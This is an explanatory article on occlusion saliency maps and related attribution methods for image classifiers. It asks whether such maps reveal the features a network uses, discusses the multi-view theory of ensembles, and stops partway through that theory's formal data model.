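# Do occlusion saliency maps show which features image classifiers use?

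## Saliency maps, image features and what it means for a network to use one

A saliency map scores each part of an input image by its importance to a neural network's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the image, brightest where the scores are highest. An attribution method is any procedure that produces such a map for a given network, image and output. One of the oldest attribution methods produces an occlusion map by covering regions of the image in turn and measuring how much the output changes.

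If the heatmap for a photograph of a car highlights the wheels, many viewers would conclude that the network recognises cars by their wheels. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the same inference with a cat, where the heatmap highlights the ears and the viewer concludes that ears matter most to the network in classifying the image as a cat.

The history of the wheel example is a reason for caution. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, revisits the occlusion experiments that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014. In one of their pictures, the score fell most when a grey square covered a big wheel. But that score was for the class "Car Wheel", so the drop is unsurprising and doesn't show how the network finds a car.

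### From pixels to a score

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "car", "truck" and "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled images. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 5 for "car", 3 for "truck" and 0 for "cat" give probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. If the truck logit then drops to 1, the probability of "car" rises to about 98%, even though the car logit has not changed. Any measurement of a change in the classifier's output therefore has to specify whether it uses logits or probabilities.

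A convolutional network moves small grids of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. This produces a chart for each grid of where one small pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. The next layer applies new grids to those charts, and its units respond to larger and more complicated patterns. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found edge and curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier, and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later layers.

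A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts each patch into a list of numbers that includes its position. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's list with a weighted mix of information from the other patches, so distant parts of the image can affect one another from the first layer. A convolutional network usually needs many layers to combine information from distant parts.

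Neither design includes code for detecting wheels. If a network has a wheel detector, training produced it, and someone has to search the trained network to find it.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Much of the trouble with heatmaps comes from the word "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that in research on language models the word can refer to different quantities, which call for different experiments. It is used at least as loosely in work on images.

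The word "feature" sometimes means a region of one image, such as the pixels at the lower left of a photograph that show a front wheel. In another photograph, the wheel may be somewhere else or out of sight.

Sometimes "feature" means a pattern that recurs in the data. Wheels, for example, appear in thousands of photographs at different sizes and angles, and more often with cars than with cats.

A feature can also be part of the network itself, either a single unit or a direction (a weighted combination of the units in a layer). Olah and colleagues use the word in this sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) further requires that the activity of an internal structure both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. It also warns that a structure researchers have found and can manipulate may be only one of several that represent the concept in the network.

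Patterns in the data and features inside the network are related. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), for example, defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes. But the two do not correspond one to one. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found that another unit in the same network detects cars, and that the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs.

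A saliency map highlights a region, which can contain several features. A highlighted patch over a car's wheel contains a circle, dark rubber, spokes, the lower edge of the bodywork and perhaps a strip of shadow on the road. A network that responded to any one of these could produce much the same map. Krishna and Kamath (2026) therefore distinguish two questions in *Interpretability*, a university lecture on vision models: which pixels contributed to the prediction for one image, and which features the model learned during training. The claim that a network "recognises cars by their wheels" is an answer to the second question.

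Theories of deep learning are also about learned features. The multi-view theory holds that a class such as "car" has several features that are each enough to identify it. It concerns both patterns in the data and the internal features a network learns for them, as does any claim about a network's feature set, meaning the features it relies on for a class. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare attribution with behaviourism in psychology, since both relate inputs to outputs and leave internal representations aside. They regard the study of behaviour and the study of representations as complementary, and this seems fair. Because attribution leaves representations aside, inferring a feature set from a heatmap requires evidence from outside the heatmap.

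### What it means to use a feature

A network uses a feature on a given image if changing the feature changes the output through the network's computation on that image. The definition is causal because a network can carry information about a feature without using it. Krishna and Kamath give an example from models that combine vision and language. A model's internal representations of an image can encode the information needed to outline the objects in it, but the model can still leave that information unused and fail at tasks that require it.

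Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) answers that "Use implies causality." *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could get the property wrong. Its example is a small circuit in which one variable records whether two faces have the same expression. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the variable to "different", the circuit gives the wrong final answer, which shows that it was relying on the variable.

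The wheel case works the same way. Let *y*(*x*) be the car logit for photograph *x*, and let *h* be the activity of a wheel detector somewhere in the network. The network uses that detector on *x* if forcing *h* to some other value *h*′, with everything before it in the chain left alone, gives

*y*(*x*; *h* := *h*′) ≠ *y*(*x*).

An occlusion experiment instead compares *y*(*x*) with *y*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the photograph with the wheel covered. Covering the wheel may well deactivate the wheel detector, but it also changes the activation of every other unit that was responding to something in that area, and the grey square can activate additional units. A drop in the logit shows that the output depends on something about that region, under that way of covering it, but doesn't show which internal feature mediated the effect.

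The strength of a causal claim also matters. Joshi and colleagues use a three-level scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the lowest level, association, wheel-detector activity goes along with "car" predictions. At the second, intervention, altering the detector changes predictions over a set of images. At the highest, counterfactual, the claim is about a single case, such as that the output for this photograph would have been different if the detector had been inactive. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the level above, and a counterfactual about one photograph does not establish a rule for all cars.

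Saliency maps can still suggest good experiments. In a case Krishna and Kamath describe, a map suggested that a classifier was identifying the class "carton" by watermarks. Researchers then added watermarks to other images to see whether the predictions changed. That test was needed to show that the classifier used watermarks.

### Necessary and sufficient

A sound causal claim about an image region can mean that the region is sufficient for the network's classification or that it is necessary. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call these two notions "the building blocks of all successful explanations". Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define them for pixels. A set of pixels is sufficient if the network still returns the original class when a mask replaces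 all the other pixels. It is a minimal sufficient region if removing any more pixels would make it insufficient. A region is necessary if masking only that region changes the class.

If a network would answer "car" from the wheels alone or from the windows alone, the wheels are sufficient for that prediction but not necessary, because the windows sustain it when the wheels are covered. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this point for models in general: a sufficient set can fail to be necessary because the rest of the input also contains important features. The paper defines both properties to within a tolerance ε. A set *S* is sufficient if the model's average output, with *S* fixed and the rest drawn at random from a reference distribution, is within ε of the original output. *S* is necessary if randomising it brings the output within ε of what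 the model produces when the whole input is random. This is stricter than requiring the predicted class to change, since covering a car's wheels might change the prediction to "truck" and still leave the output far from what the model produces on random input.

Sufficiency is also fragile, because adding a few pixels to a sufficient set can change the classification. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a standard network, ResNet50, to return "ladybug". Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to "adolescent newt", although the network classified the complete photograph as a ladybug. A minimal sufficient region can also preserve the class but lose nearly all the confidence. In a picture of a washbasin, confidence fell from 0.6 for the whole image to 0.04 for the sufficient pixels.

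### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map that highlights a car's wheels looks right because many people would point to the wheels if asked what makes it a car. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They were writing about language systems, but the distinction applies directly to image classifiers. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

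A map can have either property without the other. *GLIMPSE* (2025) reports maps for a vision-language model that matched human attention poorly on questions the model answered correctly. In one, the map highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players. Court lines are good evidence of which sport is being played, so the map may still have been accurate.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart, with and without an extra training objective that encourages consistent heatmaps. The brightest pixel of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in 36% of cases with the objective and 27% without it. There was no matching gain on three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore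 parts of the image in order of their importance on the map. The score improved on one test, got worse on another and did not change on the third. The experiment covered a single dataset and a single random seed, so the small differences deserve little weight. Earlier work had also shown that the tumour type in these scans can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a network uses those parts, a map that highlights only the tumour would be misleading.

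### What a map would have to get right

Four things stand between a heatmap and a feature set: location, identity, completeness and combination.

Location is the requirement that attribution methods address most directly. The bright area must be where the output depends on the image. Even so, these methods miss some properties, because those properties have no location. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, points out that general attributes, such as colour, do not belong to individual pixels, and that a heatmap may lead people to give such attributes too little weight.

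Identity means knowing which pattern in the bright area the network responds to. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they do not show why the network scored the picture differently for the two classes. Methods that test for named concepts try to provide this information. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) examines an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian" and attributes more than half of the dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted". An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the animal's hide without showing that the spots mattered. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of behavioural experiments, concludes that saliency maps alone are of little use to people when the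 location of a feature does not reveal what the feature is.

A complete account includes every feature the network relies on for the class, including any that would sustain the prediction if the others were missing. A saliency map covers one image, as Bau notes, so it cannot show features that are absent from that image. A photograph of a car from the front, for example, may show its headlights but not its side windows. A map can also miss features that are in the image if the method highlights only necessary regions and the network has a substitute for each feature.

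A heatmap does not show how features combine. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that methods which offer heatmaps as explanations assume the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. If a network needs both wheels and windows to answer "car", covering either one removes the prediction, so both light up, just as they would if each added its own share to the score. The car unit that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. A heatmap can mark both places, but it cannot show that the unit depends on their arrangement.

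## How occlusion and other attribution methods compute a map

Attribution methods all assign a number to each pixel or region, but they compute different quantities. Some cover parts of the image and rerun the network, while others use signals inside the network without covering anything. Occlusion is the simplest method to carry out and the easiest to define exactly.

### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. For a trained network, a photograph and a class, their procedure has four steps:

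1. Run the network on the untouched photograph and record its output for the class.
2. Place a grey square over the top left corner, run the network again and record the new output.
3. Move the square by a fixed step, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
4. Arrange the outputs in a grid according to the square's position, and colour the grid as a heatmap.

Let *f*(*x*) be the output for the chosen class on photograph *x*. The occlusion score of a region *r* is

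*A*(*r*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *r* replaced by the fill value).

Each value in an occlusion map is the classifier's output for the full image minus its output with one region covered. Zeiler and Fergus plotted only the output with the region covered, so low values mark the important regions in their maps. The output for the full image is the same at every position, so subtracting from it only swaps high and low values.

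Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of "car", and the square covers one ninth of the picture at a time. The table shows the probability of "car" with each ninth covered, and the occlusion score in brackets.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.93 (−0.03) |
| Middle | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.70 (0.20) | 0.85 (0.05) |
| Bottom | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.35) |

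Computing this map takes ten runs of the network. The map is brightest in the two bottom corners, where the wheels might be. Covering the top right of the image raised the probability of "car". *Grad-CAM* (2016) interprets such increases as a possible sign that the covered region contains evidence for a confusable class, such as part of a lorry in the background.

The stride is usually smaller than the square, so each pixel lies under several squares and their scores must be combined. *Grad-CAM* stores each drop at the square's location. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) instead adds the relative drop, 1 − *p*(masked)/*p*(original), to every pixel under the square and then divides the map by its total. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 therefore adds as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Dividing by the total also discards the absolute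 size of the drops, so a network whose output barely changed under any square can produce as vivid a heatmap as one whose output changed a lot.

### What the first occlusion maps showed

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They published occlusion maps for three test photographs. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

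For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the feature map (the chart that one grid of weights produces) with the strongest response in the fifth layer. This map often responded to a different part of the photograph than the one that most affected the output. In the "Car Wheel" photograph, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, while the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound among several other objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, but the output depended on the dog. They attribute this mismatch to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once.

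They concluded that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and does not use only the broad scene. Three photographs can show that this happens, but not how often it happens.

In the 2013 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs facing the camera, and checked whether the activations in a layer rose and fell in the same pattern from dog to dog. In layer 5, the mismatch was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. By layer 7 the gap had nearly disappeared, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for the random ones. The sample is small, but the test addresses the question of learned features more directly than any single heatmap, because it measures whether an internal response recurs across images.

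### Patch size and stride

Zeiler and Fergus give neither the size of their square nor the stride, though both affect the map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a black image 224 pixels wide and slid squares of five sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels wide, across it. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because too much of the ball stayed visible for the score to change. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square until the area was larger than the ball. It grew because a larger square overlaps the ball at more positions. A 53-pixel square overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 71 positions along each axis, so the highlighted area can be almost four times as wide as the ball.

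Choosing a good square size requires knowing roughly how large the relevant feature is, which is part of what the map was meant to reveal. In a photograph of a car, covering part of a wheel with a much smaller square may not change the classifier's output. A much larger square covers the door and the road along with the wheel.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, with a stride of 3. Changing the patch size from 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 altered the occlusion maps more than changing common settings altered the maps of two other methods. Changing the patch size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, left the maps nearly identical, but a score for how well each map located the object still varied by about 10% of its mean for the two ordinary classifiers.

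*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), which examines networks that analyse faces, reports that larger patches made the maps fuzzier without changing the general pattern. *Grad-CAM* compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on the class "tiger cat" and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance. These criteria are sensible for choosing a readable map, but they concern how plausible it looks and do not test whether it faithfully shows what the classifier uses.

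Maps made with different patch sizes also aren't interchangeable. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared several sizes on a photograph of an elephant and reported that the results were not simple averages of each other. Covering either half of a wheel may lower the network's class score only slightly, while covering the whole wheel lowers it a lot.

The stride sets the map's resolution and the number of times the classifier must run. On an image *W* pixels wide, a square of side *p* and a stride of *s* need ((*W* − *p*)/*s* + 1)² runs, plus one for the original. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-pixel square and a stride of 8 on 224-pixel images, giving 441 positions. The 29-pixel square and stride of 3 in *SAM* give 4,356. If the stride equals the side of the square, a wheel that straddles two positions is never completely covered, and shifting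 the whole grid by half a square could change its score. A stride larger than the square leaves some pixels uncovered.

### Fill value, logit and probability

The fill value determines what counts as removing a region. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that used random pixels. Others use black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the region. If the fill resembles what it covers, the score will be close to zero even if the network relies on that region. A black square, for example, changes a black tyre much less than a white door. Blur can also understate importance, because a good classifier can usually use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred region, as Petsiuk and colleagues observe. Any fill can also add misleading evidence.

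The colour produced by a fill value of zero depends on how the image is preprocessed. In the raw image, zero is black. Many networks first subtract the average training image, so zero then corresponds to that average, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

The choice of output can change a map just as much. In the earlier example, the logits were 5 for "car", 3 for "truck" and 0 for "cat", which gave "car" a probability of 88%. If covering the wheels lowers both the car and truck logits by 1, since both vehicles have wheels, the probability of "car" only falls to 87%. If covering the car's low rear end leaves the car logit at 5 but raises the truck logit to 5, because the vehicle might now have a loading bed, the probability falls to 50%. A logit map of this photograph would therefore highlight the wheels and ignore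 the rear, while a probability map would highlight the rear and barely show the wheels. Both maps are correct, but the logit map measures the effect on the score for "car" alone, and the probability map measures the effect on its lead over the other classes.

Zeiler and Fergus plotted probabilities, as Petsiuk and colleagues did. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, usually uses the score before the softmax. A comparison between methods can therefore reflect differences in the output used as well as in the method.

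### Covering many regions at once

A sliding square covers one region at a time, so it can miss the effect of covering several regions together. For example, a classifier might give a photograph a "car" probability of 0.90 with the wheels and windows both visible, 0.70 with only the wheels visible, 0.60 with only the windows visible, and 0.10 with neither visible. Occlusion gives the wheels a score of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and the windows a score of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. These scores add up to 0.50, but covering both regions lowers the probability by 0.80.

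RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers random combinations. It draws a 7-by-7 grid of ones and zeros with equal probability, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which dims the unselected areas to black. Coarse masks are necessary because switching individual pixels on and off can disturb a classifier in odd ways, and because the number of possible pixel masks is astronomical. After *N* masks *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ, the value at pixel *u* is

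*S*(*u*) ≈ (1 / (*N* · E[*M*])) · Σᵢ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) · *M*ᵢ(*u*),

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[*M*] is the average mask value. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts it, apart from the smoothing, the number is the mean prediction over the masks that include the pixel. In the two-region example the wheels get (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80 and the windows get 0.75. A pixel of empty sky would get 0.575, the average of all four outputs, so only differences within a RISE map carry information.

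Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. When ResNet50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. To compare methods, they erased pixels in order of brightness on the map, starting with the brightest, and averaged the class probability as they went. A lower average is better. On ResNet50 the sliding square scored 0.142, Grad-CAM 0.123, LIME 0.122 and RISE 0.108. But the comparison used one size of square for all images, and the tennis-ball experiment shows how much that size matters.

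LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, first divides the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random sets of them, records the outputs and fits a linear formula,

*f*(*z*) ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ,

where *z*ⱼ is 1 if superpixel *j* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The number *w*ⱼ is the amount that showing superpixel *j* adds to the output in the best linear imitation of the network near this image. If all four images in the example count equally, the wheels get 0.45 and the windows 0.35. Bansal and colleagues found that rerunning LIME with a different random seed could change the map, and that changing the number of superpixels affected its accuracy far more.

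Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the regions in set *S* are visible. For *d* regions, the Shapley value of region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the regions could be uncovered, so the number is the average change in the output when region *i* appears, over all orders. In the example, the wheels add 0.60 if they appear first and 0.30 if they appear after the windows, an average of 0.45. The windows average 0.35. The two values add up to 0.80, the full difference between the uncovered and the covered image. They match the LIME figures here because there are only two regions. With more regions, the two methods can weight the combinations differently.

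An exact calculation for *d* regions needs all 2*ᵈ* combinations, or about 560 trillion for a 7-by-7 grid, so software samples them. The Shapley value specifies only how to average, so *v*(*S*) must be defined separately. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing the hidden regions with fixed values, drawing them from a reference distribution, and drawing them only from images consistent with what is visible. The last two agree only if the regions are statistically independent, and parts of a car are not.

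### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser design the mask. Each pixel gets a value *m*(*u*) between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). In their "deletion game", the optimiser minimises

λ · (area removed) + *f*(*x* after removal).

The constant λ sets the penalty for removing area. In the "preservation game", the optimiser instead minimises λ · (area kept) − *f*(what remains). Each pixel's value in the map is the fraction of that pixel the optimiser removes, or keeps, when it trades off area against the change in output.

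These two games can give different maps of the same behaviour. In the wheels-and-windows example, if each region has an area of one unit and λ is 0.3, removing both regions gives the lowest loss in the deletion game, 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the deletion map highlights wheels and windows. In the preservation game, keeping only the wheels gives the lowest loss, 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the map shows only the wheels. Raising λ to 0.5 makes the deletion map blank.

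An unrestricted optimiser can also change the network's output by adding artefacts to the image. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's tests it drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of removing a pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi blurred regions rather than painting over them, penalised ragged masks and shifted the mask at random during 300 steps of optimisation. The search needs the network's gradients as well as its outputs.

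One advantage of an optimised mask is that it is easy to test. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but covering the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Covering a box chosen from the optimised mask lowered the probability significantly.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version of this approach, called SEAMS. SEAMS searches over 2,000 steps for a compact mask that preserves a chosen output. It fills the rest of the image with a mixture of heavy blur and a distorted copy of the same photograph. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal summaries of the image. Changing the output changed which pixels the mask kept, so a map depends on the chosen output as well as the image.

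In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network to draw maps that score well on deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in order of importance. The heavy computation happens during training, after which the network produces a pixel-level map in a single run. This also works for vision transformers, where many masking methods give only blocky maps. Because the network is trained to do well on these tests, high scores on them are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they would be for a method built without them.

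### Methods that leave the image uncovered

The simplest alternative to masking is the gradient. Software runs the network forwards to get the class score, then works backwards through the layers to calculate ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ for every pixel at once. This derivative is the rate at which the score would change with a tiny change in the pixel, which differs from the effect of removing the pixel's content. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its gradient gives no information about a particular image.

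Gradients also vanish where the output has levelled off. For example, a toy network might output the sum of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, capped at 1. If both inputs equal 1, changing either one slightly has no effect on the output, so both gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients address this by following the output from a baseline image *x*′, usually black or grey, to the real image *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

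The software fades the photograph in from the baseline, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel's value. The result is the pixel's share of the difference in output between the baseline and the photograph. In the toy network, with a baseline of zero, the output rises during the first half of the path and then stays at 1. Each input has an average gradient of 0.5 and gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the total change of 1. Occlusion with a zero fill would give both inputs a score of zero, since either one alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

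The baseline plays the same role as the fill value in occlusion. With a black baseline, a black pixel in a tyre has *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′ = 0 and scores zero, even if the network depends on it. The scores also depend on the path. Sarpong and Commey note that other paths between the same two images preserve the total but divide it differently among the pixels.

Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, gives the recipe. For each feature map *A*ᵏ in that layer, the software averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight αᵏ. It then computes

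*L* = max(0, Σₖ αᵏ*A*ᵏ)

at each position and stretches the result over the photograph. The number is the local activity of the layer's feature maps, weighted by how strongly each one raises or lowers the class score on average, with negative totals set to zero. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the map is coarse. For GoogLeNet, a common classifier, it has just 7 by 7 cells, as *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) notes. On a 224-pixel image, each cell spans 32 pixels.

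Averaging the gradient also assumes that a feature map matters equally everywhere in the image. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and combines layers of different resolution. Combining layers made the map's brightest point fall on the object 21 percentage points more often for the smallest objects, but only 1 point more often for the largest. For a small part such as a headlight, the choice of layer may matter more than the formula.

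Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j* (its activity times the connecting weight), the basic rule is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, a unit with relevance 3 whose two inputs contributed 4 and 2 passes back 2 and 1. The number at each pixel is the share of the output score assigned to it. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, their sum approaches zero, and dividing by it makes the shares enormous. Practitioners therefore use modified rules, each of which gives a somewhat different map.

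Attribution methods measure different quantities, so their maps can be expected to disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog behind a book, which a network classified as "greyhound". The gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. This difference doesn't by itself show which map is mistaken, because the two methods were measuring different things.

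| Method | Question the number answers | Typical cost of one map | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How far does the output fall after covering this region alone? | Hundreds to thousands of runs | Outputs |
| RISE | What is the average output when this pixel stays visible? | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | Outputs |
| LIME | How much does this superpixel add in a linear imitation of the network? | 1,000 to 5,000 runs | Outputs |
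| Shapley values | What does this region add, averaged over all orders of uncovering? | 2*ᵈ* runs for *d* regions, fewer with sampling | Outputs |
| Optimised mask | Which small area is worth removing, or keeping? | 300 to 2,000 optimisation steps | Outputs and gradients |
| Trained explainer | Which pixels should come first in a deletion or insertion test? | One run, after costly training | Gradients during training |
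| Gradient | How fast does the output change with this pixel? | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | What is this pixel's share of the change from the baseline? | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Gradients |
| Grad-CAM | How active are the feature maps that favour this class here? | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients and activity of one layer |
| Relevance propagation | What share of the score do the backward rules assign to this pixel? | One forward and one backward pass | Weights and activity of every layer |

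## The multi-view theory and what it predicts for occlusion maps

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020; published at ICLR 2023) developed the multi-view theory to explain why averaging the outputs of several neural networks improves accuracy. The explanation depends on which features each network learns, so it also predicts the effect of covering part of an image.

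### Why averaging near-identical networks helps

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. In the ensembles that Allen-Zhu and Li study, the networks share a design, a training procedure and a set of training images, and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, ten ResNet-28-10 networks had an average test accuracy of 81.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Averaging their outputs raised the accuracy to 84.69%.

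The gain is puzzling because all ten networks had already reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images and had almost the same test scores, so there was no bad network for the others to correct. The size of the combined model doesn't explain the gain either. When Allen-Zhu and Li joined four such networks and trained their sum as one model, it reached only 81.83%.

Averaging 100 networks is typically no better than averaging ten, according to Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, an account of the work for a wider audience. The article presents this as evidence against another possible explanation, that averaging cancels random errors. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, and averaging those networks hardly ever improved accuracy. They concluded that ensembles work because of some structure in real photographs.

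A single network can also get most of the benefit. In knowledge distillation, a new network is trained to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities, such as 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% car, instead of just the label "cat" used in ordinary training. A distilled ResNet-28-10 reached 83.81%. In self-distillation, the new network learns from a single network of the same design instead of an ensemble, and it reached 83.56%. A single network therefore has the capacity to exceed the 81.51% it reached with ordinary training.

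### Four features for two classes

Allen-Zhu and Li's informal example has two classes with two views each. The views might be wheels and windows for cars, and ears and eyes for cats. Of the images in each class:

- 80% show both views at full strength.
- 10% show only the first view.
- 10% show only the second view.

Every image also contains one feature from the other class, at a tenth of full strength. For example, a car's headlight may look slightly like a cat's eye.

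A network that has learned only wheels can recognise 90% of the cars. It can memorise the remaining training images, but that doesn't help with new ones, so its test accuracy is 90%. An ensemble in which some networks learned wheels and others learned windows can recognise every car. The exact percentages don't matter much; *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses 60%, 20% and 20% when it applies the example to training on deliberately perturbed images.

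The faint traces explain why distillation works. For an image of a car whose headlights resemble cat's eyes, an ensemble that has learned all four features produces car and cat scores in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while a network that never learned the cat's-eye feature produces 2 to 0. The network has to learn that feature to match the ensemble's scores, even though it already classifies the image correctly.

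### The formal data model

In the formal version there are *k* classes, and an image is a list of *P* patches, *X* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ), each of which is a vector of *d* numbers. Each class *j* has two views, represented by vectors *v*ⱼ,₁ and *v*ⱼ,₂ of length 1. All these vectors are perpendicular to one another. A patch *p* that carries the feature *v* has the form

*x*ₚ = *z*ₚ*v* + small amounts of other features + random noise,

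where *z*ₚ is the strength of the feature in that patch. Each feature occupies a small, fixed number of patches, which can be anywhere in the image, and its total strength is the sum of *z*ₚ over those patches.

In a multi-view image, each view of the correct class has a total strength of at least 1, while any feature from another class has at most 0.4. In a single-view image, only one view of the correct class reaches 1. The fraction of single-view images is μ, which would be 20% in the informal example.

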